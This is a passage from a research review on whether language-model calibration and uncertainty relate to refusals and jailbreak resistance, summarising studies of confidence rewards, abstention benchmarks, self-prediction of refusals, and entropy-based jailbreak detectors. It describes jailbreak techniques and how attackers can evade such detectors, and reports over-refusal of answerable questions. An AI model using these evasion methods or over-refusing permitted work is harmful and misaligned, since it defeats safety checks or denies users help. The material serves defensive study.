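Here r is the score of the response without its confidence statement, a is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a is 0, a response stated with full confidence earns 2 when its score is 1 and −2 when its score is −1. With no confidence, either response earns 0. The model therefore earns more by stating high confidence in good responses and low confidence in bad ones.

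On step-by-step math problems, this method gave Llama 3 8B slightly higher accuracy than standard RLHF and a lower ECE (15.5% compared with 25.7%). Leng and colleagues also found that the two methods produced similar scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, which test general ability.

The formula could still affect safety by weakening the penalty for harmful responses, though only on prompts that ask for confidence. If a refusal scores 1 and compliance with a harmful request scores −1, a confident refusal earns the highest reward. But a model that complies can avoid a below-average reward by saying it has no confidence in its response.

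Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers. This reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5% on new questions from the same datasets. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning reduced ECE from 19.5% to 2.4%, while temperature scaling reduced it to 11.3%. Fine-tuning also raised the model's accuracy from 62.3% to 64.1%. On science questions from a dataset not used in training, its ECE fell from 12.1% to 6.9%. The improvement came from training on correct answers, not from undoing the earlier preference training.

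Xiao and colleagues checked whether their models kept the benefits of preference training by measuring how often a judge preferred the models' responses and how well the models could pick the better of two responses. The results were generally close to those of the original models.

Ma and colleagues argue that training a reasoning model for accuracy and training it for calibration change its weights in conflicting ways, so they separated the two objectives. On math and coding problems, their method was about as accurate as a standard training method and had the best calibration of the methods compared.

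The main results of these three studies do not include refusals or attack success rates. They show that better calibration is compatible with general ability, but a model can score well on everyday requests and still have stopped refusing some requests it used to refuse.

### When harmless training weakens refusals

The closest measurements come from research on truthfulness. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B with two published methods for making models more truthful. Both raised accuracy on TruthfulQA but also raised the attack success rate on AdvBench and StrongReject, two collections of harmful requests.

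Mahmoud and colleagues also shifted the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with false answers. A mild shift raised the TruthfulQA score from 14.4% to 15.6% and the attack success rate on AdvBench from 0.8% to 2.2%. The strongest shift raised them to 26.1% and 74.8%. The researchers attribute the joint increase to attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contribute to both false answers and refusals.

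They then fine-tuned the model on harmless commonsense questions. The table shows its accuracy on such questions and the success rates of attacks on it, as judged by the guard model Llama Guard 3.

| Training | Accuracy | AdvBench | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.8% | 0.77% | 0.32% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.2% | 9.23% | 9.90% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 80.8% | 2.88% | 0.96% |
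| Fine-tuning that protects refusals | 82.7% | 0.58% | 0.00% |

Low-rank fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights instead of changing all the existing ones. It improved accuracy more than ordinary fine-tuning and weakened refusals less, so refusals did not weaken in proportion to the gain in accuracy. The protective method removes the part of each update that would alter features linked to refusal. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it also uses 200 harmful prompts.

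Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure calibration, and a model can become more truthful without becoming better calibrated. Safety and factual reliability also appear to be partly separate. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* cites research in which models learned to admit deliberate safety violations, but this did not carry over to admitting false statements of fact.

The fine-tuning results still matter for calibration because Xiao and colleagues used a similar procedure, low-rank fine-tuning on harmless multiple-choice questions. Their models could have lost some refusals for the same reason, even if better calibration has no effect on safety. To separate the two effects, a researcher could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same questions for the same number of steps, with a calibration objective for only one of them. The researcher would then test both copies with the same attacks,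 judge and number of tries. If the copy with the calibration objective ended up better calibrated than the other, a difference in attack success would be evidence about calibration and not just fine-tuning.

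## Whether models that know their own uncertainty refuse more reliably

A model that can estimate when it is likely to be wrong can decline to answer in those cases. That ability is not enough for handling harmful requests, which the model should refuse even when its answer would be correct. Because the two kinds of refusal depend on different judgments, a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

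### Questions a model can't answer and requests it should refuse

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a question that calls for abstention: a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks how much to give. Nobody can work out the dose without the dog's weight. If the owner instead asks for help forging a prescription, the model should give a safety refusal, even if it could write one accurately.

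Now suppose someone asks how much prednisone would kill a neighbor's dog, again without giving its weight. The model has two reasons not to answer, its uncertainty about the dose and the harm the answer could do. If the person adds the weight, the uncertainty shrinks but the harm stays the same, so a model that declined only because it was uncertain would now answer.

Tomani and colleagues used the entropy of Llama 2 models' outputs to flag wrong answers to trivia questions and unsafe responses to AttaQ, a set of adversarial prompts. They tested the models before and after RLHF.

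| Llama 2 version | AUROC for wrong trivia answers | Safe responses to AttaQ | AUROC for unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.76 | 7.4% | 0.57 |
| After RLHF | 0.82 | 92.1% | 0.78 |

Even before RLHF, the model's uncertainty predicted its wrong answers well, but the model gave safe responses to very few of the adversarial prompts. Vicuna, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on example conversations, was much safer, with safe responses to 54.1% of the prompts. Its uncertainty still didn't predict which responses were unsafe, with an AUROC of 0.48, where 0.5 is chance.

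The 0.78 after RLHF may also overstate how well uncertainty indicates harm. For these results, Tomani and colleagues used keywords to decide whether a response was safe. The entropy measure adds up uncertainty over all tokens, so longer responses tend to score higher, and stock refusals tend to be short and predictable. The measure may therefore have partly separated stock refusals from longer answers.

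Counting hedging words worked for detecting unanswerable questions (an AUROC of 0.75 after RLHF), but it was almost no better than chance at detecting unsafe responses to AttaQ (0.51).

Developers can train the two kinds of refusal separately. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes models that learn to begin each refusal with a special marker for one of five kinds of reason. A developer can then adjust how often the model refuses for each kind of reason while the model is in use. The paper calls this calibrating refusals, which is different from making the model's probabilities match outcomes.

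### How well models predict their own refusals

Gondil had four models predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests. The requests covered ten sensitive topics, including weapons, fraud and self-harm, and ranged from harmless educational questions to clearly harmful demands. The models saw each request in its original wording and in two paraphrases.

Gondil separates how well a model distinguishes the two outcomes (its sensitivity, d′) from its general tendency to predict one of them (its bias, c):

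d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of refused requests for which the model had predicted refusal. The false alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it had predicted refusal. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A negative c means the model is biased towards predicting refusal.

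For example, a model with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% has a d′ of about 2.6 and no bias (c = 0). If it starts predicting refusal more readily, the rates might rise to 98% and 30%. Its d′ is still about 2.6, but c falls to −0.76. If the model refuses one request in five, the share of its predictions that are correct drops from 90% to 76%.

The four models differed in both respects:

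| Model | d′ | c | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy at top confidence | Share of predictions at top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 98.3% | 85.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 96.4% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 89.8% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | 0.216 | 76.3% | 79.1% |

Llama's bias was strong enough that only 68.7% of its predictions were right on requests that it almost always answered.

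Gondil suggests trusting a model's most confident predictions and sending the others to a person. This works for Sonnet 4.5, whose top-confidence predictions were 98.3% accurate and covered 85% of cases. For GPT-5.2, it would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point. Top-confidence predictions accounted for 80% of GPT-5.2's errors but also 87% of all its predictions, so its confidence does little to identify the errors. Llama was less accurate when it was fully confident: 76.3%, compared with about 94% otherwise, as the figures in the table imply.

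Gondil recommends recalibrating overconfident models such as GPT-5.2 before relying on their confidence. Recalibration could make GPT-5.2's top rating mean 90%, which would be about right on average. But it couldn't separate right predictions from wrong ones with the same rating.

The models had the most trouble with requests that they refused in some wordings and answered in others. GPT-5.2's d′ was 1.78 for requests it consistently answered and 0.51 for those it usually answered. A model that makes the same prediction for all three wordings of such a request can be right at most two thirds of the time, because it normally refuses one or two of them. GPT-5.2's accuracy was close to this limit, at 66% for requests it usually answered and 69% for those it usually refused. The Claude models reached 75% to 79%, which suggests that they could sometimes predict the effect of the wording.

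The three wordings give three responses per request, so a request's refusal rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. This also explains why Gondil found almost no requests with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. Gondil instead takes the finding as a sign that the models' behavior is rarely ambiguous.

Consistency across wordings matters for jailbreaks, since an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model answers. GPT-5.2 gave mixed responses to 75 of the 300 requests, the Claude models to between 32 and 38, and Llama to only 18. Llama was the most consistent model but the worst calibrated. Not all of these requests were harmful, so the counts don't measure resistance to attack, but they show that good forecasts and stable refusals don't always go together.

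The ranking also depends on what counts as a refusal. The main results include partial refusals, in which a model declines one part of a request but helps with another. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed, at 79.7%.

The experiment used only direct requests, not jailbreak prompts, so it doesn't show whether a model can predict whether a disguised request will get past its refusals. A correct prediction also doesn't show that the model responded properly. A model that complied with every harmful request, and always predicted this with full confidence, would have perfect prediction accuracy and an ECE of zero.

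Some errors suggest a gap between recognizing harm and refusing. Sonnet 4 predicted that it would refuse but then complied 60 times, and made the opposite error 3 times. Its error rate was 20.7% on requests Gondil labeled "likely harmful" and 9.0% on borderline ones. Gondil suggests that models recognize the likely harmful requests as harmful but are less strict when they respond than when they predict.

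### Declining to give wrong answers

Research on abstention usually measures whether a model avoids wrong answers rather than harmful ones. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models on questions about supplied passages in *RefusalBench*. They altered the questions or passages to introduce problems such as contradictory revenue figures or a missing name. The model should still answer after a subtle change, but after a larger one it should decline and choose the correct reason from a list.

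The models were badly calibrated on questions about single passages. Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.286, and GPT-4.1 the highest, at 0.546. When GPT-4.1 gave its highest confidence rating, 90% to 100%, it was right only 40.6% of the time. Each model gave that rating to between 73% and 99% of its responses.

The models are probably better at deciding whether to answer than these figures suggest, because a refusal counts as correct only if the model also gives the right reason. GPT-4o gave the right reason in only 54.1% of cases where it was right to decline. Some of the confident errors could therefore be justified refusals with the wrong explanation.

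GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined 62.8% of those it should have answered. o4-mini wrongly answered 21.5% and wrongly declined 17.8%. A safety test that contains only harmful requests would miss this kind of over-refusal, so a model that refuses almost everything would look reliable. *RefusalBench* contains no harmful requests, and Muhamed and colleagues distinguish the refusals it tests from refusals on policy grounds. GPT-4.1's ECE of 0.546 on *RefusalBench* therefore doesn't measure how easily the model can be jailbroken.

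Oehri, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, propose a system called UniCR that turns uncertainty into a decision about whether to answer. It combines several kinds of evidence:

- the probabilities of the answer's tokens
- agreement among several sampled answers
- support from retrieved documents
- the results of tools such as software tests

A small additional model turns this evidence into a calibrated probability that the answer is correct, and UniCR answers only if this probability is above a threshold. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining, the best rule is to answer when the probability of being correct is at least 0.8. An operator can also limit the error rate, for example to 5% of the answers given. UniCR then looks for the threshold that lets it answer the most questions within that limit.

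The idea is sound for factual errors, but one of the paper's two ways of choosing a threshold uses a backwards formula. With a tolerance of 5%, it would let through about 95% of the wrong answers in the calibration data. The method's statistical guarantee also assumes that later questions resemble the calibration data, and an attacker's prompts are unlikely to.

UniCR counts a correct answer as a success even if the answer is harmful. In the neighbor's dog example, giving the dog's weight would raise the probability of a correct answer, so UniCR would be more likely to answer. Abstention can prevent harm when the model doesn't know enough to help, but this protection weakens as models learn more. A system using UniCR would still need safety training or a guard model to stop correct but harmful answers.

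Better internal estimates of uncertainty don't guarantee better decisions about when to decline, even without an attacker. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models can internally detect that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) finds that models also abstain when they could answer. When given "Unknown" as an option on true-or-false questions, they often chose it for questions they could answer, even though their internal activity still contained the correct answer.

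### Reasoning, stated confidence and resistance to attack

Reasoning models seem to offer evidence that calibration and resistance to attack improve together. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same underlying models. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, R1-Distill-Qwen had an expected calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for its ordinary counterpart, although the two were about equally accurate.

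This need not conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that training on verifiable rewards makes reasoning models too confident in wrong answers, because a model can be overconfident and still be better calibrated than an ordinary chat model. Yoon and colleagues also found that their reasoning models rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

To find out why reasoning helped, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning before it gave its answer and confidence. Removing the passages in which it explored alternatives or revisited earlier steps raised the ECE from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised it to 0.109, but also raised the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. This second edit made the model more overconfident but better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A defense that blocks the least confident responses depends on this ranking, so it could still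 benefit from a change that worsens calibration.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, OpenAI researchers Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested how well the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini resisted attacks when given different amounts of computation for reasoning. They did not train the models against the attacks. In one set of tests, the attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer to a math problem. With enough reasoning, the success rate of many of these attacks fell towards zero.

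They also had 40 people try to get o1-preview to produce prohibited content. Testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three levels in between were all close to 16, so the improvement wasn't steady. When the researchers reused prompts that had succeeded at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

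More reasoning did not help against every attack. An automated attacker that rephrased harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. The rephrasing often removed the signs of harmful intent, so answering no longer clearly broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model's rules and the judge's, rather than a lack of robustness. Longer reasoning can't settle what an ambiguous rule should prohibit, though it can help a model apply a clear one.

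Neither study shows that better calibration makes models harder to jailbreak, because Yoon and colleagues did not test jailbreaks and Zaremba and colleagues did not measure calibration. Reasoning could improve calibration by giving the model time to check its answer, and independently improve jailbreak resistance by giving it time to apply its rules. Correcting a reasoning model's stated confidence afterwards would also improve its calibration without changing how it responds to attacks.

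Other studies that varied the amount of reasoning also suggest that its benefits for robustness and calibration are separate. Some used budget forcing, which controls how long a model reasons, for example by adding "Wait" when it is about to stop. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that budget forcing made smaller open models more robust, but Yoon and colleagues found that it did not necessarily improve calibration. The table compares these results with those for abstention.

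| Study | Outcome measured | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | calibration of stated confidence | no consistent improvement |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | abstention on unanswerable questions | generally worse |
| Muhamed and colleagues | correct refusals on altered questions | improvement of less than 1 percentage point |
| Wu and colleagues | robustness to attacks | better, but worse if the attacker can access the reasoning |
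| Zaremba and colleagues | robustness to attacks | usually better, with little gain on ambiguous requests |

The studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if longer reasoning protects models mainly by improving their calibration, then calibration and resistance to jailbreaks should improve together, and so far they have not done so consistently.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning models often invented missing information and gave a definite answer, even when their reasoning had expressed doubt. A reasoning model may therefore describe its uncertainty more accurately but act on it less.

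Comparing many models would not solve the problem by itself. Suppose two older models have ECEs of 0.20 and 0.15, and attacks succeed 40% of the time on both. Two newer models have ECEs of 0.08 and 0.04, and attacks succeed 10% of the time on both. Across all four models, better calibration goes with greater resistance, but within each generation the better-calibrated model is no more resistant. The developers may have improved calibration and safety training at the same time.

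How much reasoning helps can depend on a model's earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra computation adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that model size does not explain this. If a well-calibrated reasoning model resists attacks better than a poorly calibrated one, the difference could come from earlier training against attacks rather than from calibration.

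Combining calibration figures from one paper with attack success rates from another is also risky. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, changing only the number and arrangement of attempts reversed which of two attacks looked more successful. A sound comparison would measure calibration and resistance on the same model versions, under one test procedure, and include only models with similar safety training.

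## Using a model's uncertainty to detect jailbreaks

Developers train chat models both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak prompt brings the two into conflict, so it may make the model uncertain whether to comply or refuse. Several groups of researchers have tried to detect jailbreaks by measuring the model's uncertainty on each prompt and flagging the prompt if the score passes a threshold.

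A detector that flags high entropy in a model's choice between refusing and complying can catch jailbreaks that leave both outcomes likely, but not those that make compliance almost certain. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and it refuses a plainly harmful request with 95% probability and complies with an ordinary request with 95% probability. The entropy is 0.20 nats in both cases. If a disguise lowers the probability of refusing the harmful request to 55%, the entropy rises to 0.69, almost the maximum, and the detector can flag the prompt. If a better disguise lowers that probability to 5%, the entropy is 0.20 again, the same as for the ordinary request.

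The alarm only has to score attacks higher than harmless prompts, so it needs good discrimination, not good calibration. The same is true of a system that withholds a model's most uncertain responses. Entropy isn't the probability of an attack, so a score of 0.69 can't be compared with how often attacks occur. Even when a detector gives probabilities, calibrating them may not help. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) found that temperature scaling improved the calibration of a detector of prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), but the detector still missed the same attacks.

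### Convoluted requests

An early test comes from Steindl, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Obfuscation Attacks and Large Language Model Uncertainty*. They took three harmful requests that Llama 2 chat models refuse and rewrote them in such convoluted language that the models usually answered. They then sampled 25 responses to each prompt and calculated the entropy. As a possible defense, they also had the larger model simplify the convoluted prompts and measured the entropy again. The averages over the three requests were:

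| Llama 2 version | Original request | Convoluted | Simplified again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 142 | 346 | 180 |
| 70 billion parameters | 88 | 265 | 115 |

Convoluted wording at least doubled the entropy for every request on both models. However, these values are so large that they seem to be totals over whole responses, and Steindl and colleagues describe no correction for length. If every token adds 0.6, a refusal of 200 tokens totals 120 and an answer of 600 tokens, the longest they allowed, totals 360. Longer answers could therefore explain much of the increase. The experiment also included no harmless requests in convoluted language, so it can't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the style.

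### The first tokens of the response

Three of the same researchers were also involved in a larger study that avoids the length problem. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, look only at the first ten tokens of a response and average over them. Their score, TokenSAR, gives more weight to tokens that matter for the meaning:

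TokenSAR = Σ w_i × (−ln p_i)

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of its response. The weight w_i reflects how much deleting that token would change the meaning of its sentence, and the weights add up to 1. In these tests the model always wrote its most likely token, so a higher score in effect means lower token confidence. A score of 0.15 corresponds to a typical token probability of 86%, and a score of 0.44 corresponds to 64%.

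Rubenbauer and colleagues tested eight open models on 50 harmless prompts, 50 plainly harmful ones and 50 attacks that embedded harmful requests in jailbreak text. The table shows the average of the middle half of the scores for six of the models.

| Model | Harmless | Plainly harmful | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
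| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Attacks scored well above harmless prompts on the first four models. Every attack on Falcon3 failed, so the low scores there probably reflect confident refusals. Most attacks on Vicuna succeeded, but they scored slightly lower than harmless prompts.

The alarm flags any prompt that scores higher than 75% of a sample of harmless prompts. On Llama 3 8B it caught every successful attack, and 72% of the prompts it flagged were successful attacks. The guard model Llama Guard 3 caught only half of the successful attacks. But it was given the same ten-token responses, and Rubenbauer and colleagues note that it needs much more text. On Vicuna the alarm caught 33% of successful attacks and Llama Guard 3 caught 85%.

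This threshold flags about a quarter of harmless prompts by design. In the earlier example of a million requests with 100 jailbreak attempts, that would mean about 250,000 false alarms. The real rate could be higher. The researchers also had a larger collection of prompts, which they treated as harmless because Llama 3 8B had answered them. The average score in that collection was 0.24, above the threshold of 0.21 from the original 50 prompts, so the threshold would probably flag about half of the collection.

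Rubenbauer and colleagues expect uncertainty-based detection to work only on models with safety training, which is how they explain its failure on Vicuna. But the DeepSeek model answered 94% of the plainly harmful requests, by a rough keyword count, and still had one of the largest increases in uncertainty under attack. Conflict with refusal training therefore may not be the main cause of the increase. Unusual attack text could be enough to make a model less certain.

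The attacks also varied little. All 50 attacks on a given model used the same jailbreak text and differed only in the request inside it, so the experiment is closer to a test of one attack per model than of 50. On the DeepSeek model, the scores at the 25th and 75th percentiles were both 0.81, possibly because nearly all the responses began in the same way.

In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) detect jailbreaks using only the model's confidence in the first token of its response. Against the automated attack AutoDAN, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 2 7B but 0.16 on Vicuna 7B. Vicuna's score is well below 0.5, which means it was usually more confident on attack prompts than on harmless ones, whereas the method treats low confidence as a sign of an attack. Placing a short, reassuring instruction before every prompt raised the AUROC to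 0.94 on Llama and 0.79 on Vicuna, because it increased confidence more on harmless prompts than on attacks.

Chen and colleagues also used temperature scaling, which can change how prompts rank here because the first token has more than two alternatives. Scaling raised these values slightly, to 0.96 and 0.80. But they chose the temperature that gave the best attack detection rather than the best calibration, so the gain isn't evidence that better calibration helps detection.

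Measuring uncertainty over complete responses doesn't necessarily work better. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes an experiment with semantic entropy that was part of an attempt at autonomous AI research. Semantic entropy groups several responses by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. In this experiment, it was worse at separating harmful from harmless prompts than simpler measures of how similar the responses were.

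### Uncertainty while the model reads the prompt

A language model also predicts each token of the prompt as it reads, so researchers can measure its uncertainty before it writes anything. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) did this at eight depths in each of three models. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at a middle layer into probabilities for the next token.

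Nikolenko and colleagues compared average entropy over the prompt with measures of how entropy changes from one token to the next. If entropy is 5, 4, 3 and 2 over the four tokens of one prompt, and 2, 5, 3 and 4 over the tokens of another, the average is 3.5 for both, but entropy falls at all three steps in the first prompt and at only one in the second. They call the share of steps in the direction typical of harmful prompts "monotonicity". Harmful prompts typically have falling entropy in Llama and Qwen and rising entropy in Gemma.

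The table gives the AUROC for separating harmful requests from ordinary ones on one pair of datasets, measured about two thirds of the way through each model's layers.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Monotonicity | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

Nikolenko and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that average entropy is not very informative and that the useful signal is strongest in the middle layers. Another measure of trend, the rank correlation between entropy and position in the prompt, had an AUROC that fell from 0.80 in Gemma's middle layers to 0.46 at the last layer, but on Qwen it only fell from 0.75 to 0.74. In the appendix, average entropy at the last layer reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on Llama and 0.92 on Qwen, nearly as good as monotonicity in the middle layers.

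The harmful prompts in this study were plain requests, not jailbreaks. The Llama and Gemma versions were base models with no refusal training, so a conflict between refusing and complying can't explain the signal there. The signal may come from the wording and topics of the datasets. When Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones that resemble harmful requests, the average AUROC for monotonicity fell to 0.44 on Gemma and 0.35 on Llama and Qwen, where a harmless look-alike scored as more suspicious than a harmful request about 65% of the time.

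The weak results for average entropy in the middle layers are compatible with those of Rubenbauer and colleagues, whose alarm is also an average, because the two studies measure different text at different layers. Rubenbauer and colleagues measure the model's response at the last layer, where high uncertainty means that the model could begin its reply in several ways. The middle-layer entropy is measured on the prompt, where a high value means that the user's next word is hard to predict. A request can be easy to predict word by word even when the model could reply in several ways. The two studies also used different harmful prompts. TokenSAR rose for requests embedded in jailbreak text, but on most models it was about as low for plainly harmful requests as for harmless ones.

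There is more evidence on real jailbreak text in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, by Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026). They study attacks that append machine-generated text to a harmful request, and they look for a lasting rise in entropy where that text begins. Their detector keeps a running total:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + Z_t)

Z_t is how far the entropy at token t is above or below its normal level, which is estimated from the system prompt. The detector keeps a running total of Z_t and flags the prompt when the total passes a threshold. Twenty tokens that are each half a unit above normal add 10 to the total. A single spike of 3 is soon canceled out if the tokens after it are below normal.

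Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested six open models, each on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts. They chose the harmless prompts to match most of the attacks in perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model. Average perplexity was therefore no better than chance at separating the two groups, while the running total of entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. Keeping a total mattered more than using entropy. On Llama 2 7B, a running total of how surprising each token was had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for entropy.

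Alshaalan and Rodrigues also set the detector's threshold without examples of one type of attack, then tested it on that type. In most of these tests it did no better than a simpler method that flags short stretches of surprising text. They report that harmful requests without appended text have about the same entropy as ordinary ones, so the detector responds to the appended text rather than the harm. An attack that rewrites the whole request in natural language might not cause the rise in entropy that the detector relies on.

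### LightDefense and low uncertainty as a warning

*LightDefense* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) assumes the opposite, that low uncertainty is a sign of harm. The method alters a prompt in several ways, collects the model's responses and defines uncertainty as 1 minus their average similarity. This uncertainty correlated at −0.86 with harmfulness as rated by Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity.

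LightDefense doesn't block prompts. It changes the probabilities of the first three tokens of the response to make a refusal more likely. Yang and colleagues first compared the openings of refusals and harmful responses to 26 example requests. Tokens such as "sorry" were more likely in refusals, and tokens such as "sure" in harmful responses. LightDefense adds a multiple α of this difference to the model's token probabilities and then rescales them. The strength α depends on the uncertainty U:

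α = 4 × exp(0.6 − U) if U is at most 0.6, and α = 0 otherwise

The defense's strength is zero at U = 0.61, 4 at U = 0.60 and 7.3 at U = 0. Uncertainty therefore mainly determines whether the defense is on, and adjusts its strength somewhat once it is.

Yang and colleagues tested five jailbreak methods on two models. They also used XSTest, a collection of 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe counterparts.

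| Measure | Vicuna, no defense | Vicuna, LightDefense | Llama 2, no defense | Llama 2, LightDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, range over five methods | 83–100% | 0–2% | 0–32% | 0% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts answered | 92% | 4% | 12% | 0% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 97.8% | 96.2% | 98.7% | 97.5% |

LightDefense had little effect on harmless requests. On MT-Bench, which is scored from 1 to 10, it lowered Vicuna's score from 6.70 to 6.68 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07. The uncertainty score seems to be the reason the effect was small. When the defense was applied at the same strength to every prompt, Vicuna answered 2% of the unsafe prompts but only 62.2% of the harmless ones.

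The attack success rates may make LightDefense look more effective than it is. Yang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the response contained a stock refusal phrase, and LightDefense works by making such phrases more likely. A response that begins with an apology and then gives harmful help would count as a refusal, and they acknowledge that the model sometimes refuses at first and then complies. LightDefense also lowered a separate harmfulness score for every attack that had worked on Vicuna, but that score covered only the first 500 characters of each response.

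Two other studies also suggest that attacks can lower Vicuna's uncertainty. Chen and colleagues found that attack prompts made it more confident in its first token, and Rubenbauer and colleagues found that they made it slightly more confident over ten tokens. Both studies found the reverse on Llama 2. These results don't necessarily conflict with LightDefense's, because LightDefense measures agreement between responses to altered prompts, which can be high even if the individual tokens are uncertain. But a developer can't assume that an attack will move every measure of uncertainty in the same direction, or that it will move one measure in the same direction on every model.

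### Attackers who know the score

The main objection to these alarms is that an attacker who knows how the score works can look for a prompt that succeeds while keeping the score in the harmless range. A detector can perform very well against existing attacks because they weren't designed to evade it. Researchers have studied this problem in image classifiers for about a decade, and Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language-model defenses are now weaker than tests in that field were ten years ago. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) found that attacks adapted to existing jailbreak detectors could reduce their detection rates to almost zero.

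Chen and colleagues tested their detector against such an attacker on Vicuna 7B. Its AUROC was 0.79 to 0.86 against ordinary attacks, but 0.48, about the same as guessing, when the attacker had full access to the model and the detector. When the attacker developed the prompts on a different model, the AUROC was about 0.9. AUROC doesn't measure how many of those transferred prompts still got a harmful response from Vicuna, so some may have been easy to detect but failed as jailbreaks.

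Of the five methods in the table, only theirs has a reported result against an attacker who targets the uncertainty score.

| Method | Warning sign | Attacker who targets the score |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | low confidence in the first token | tested: AUROC of 0.48 with full access |
| Rubenbauer and colleagues | low confidence over ten tokens | not tested |
| Nikolenko and colleagues | steady change in entropy over the prompt | left to future work |
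| Alshaalan and Rodrigues | lasting rise in entropy within the prompt | no result in the main tests |
| Yang and colleagues | similar responses to altered prompts | no result reported |

Two of the studies include related attacks that do not fill this gap. Yang and colleagues describe one of their five attacks as adaptive, but they report no version that tries to switch LightDefense off by raising the uncertainty score above 0.6. Some of the attacks used by Alshaalan and Rodrigues were also designed to evade Llama Guard, but not the entropy total.

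Chen and colleagues suggest hiding the detection method from attackers. This could help a company that keeps its model private, but anyone can download an open model and test prompts against it and any published detector. Attackers can also target a model's confidence without trying to get harmful output.

An alarm can still be useful alongside other defenses, depending on how they are connected. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used theirs to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 724 of them attacks, this reduced calls to Llama Guard by 17% to 22% with little effect on detection. But a prompt with a low entropy total never reaches Llama Guard, so an attacker who can keep the total low evades both. If Llama Guard checked every prompt and the alarm only flagged additional ones, the attacker would have to evade each separately, but there would be no reduction in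 calls.

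## Calibration of the classifiers that block and score attacks

A guard model outputs a probability that a text is harmful, which researchers can check against human labels, whereas an entropy alarm's score has no fixed meaning. Judges, the classifiers that decide afterwards whether an attack succeeded, need the same check because every attack success rate depends on their verdicts.

### From two token scores to a decision

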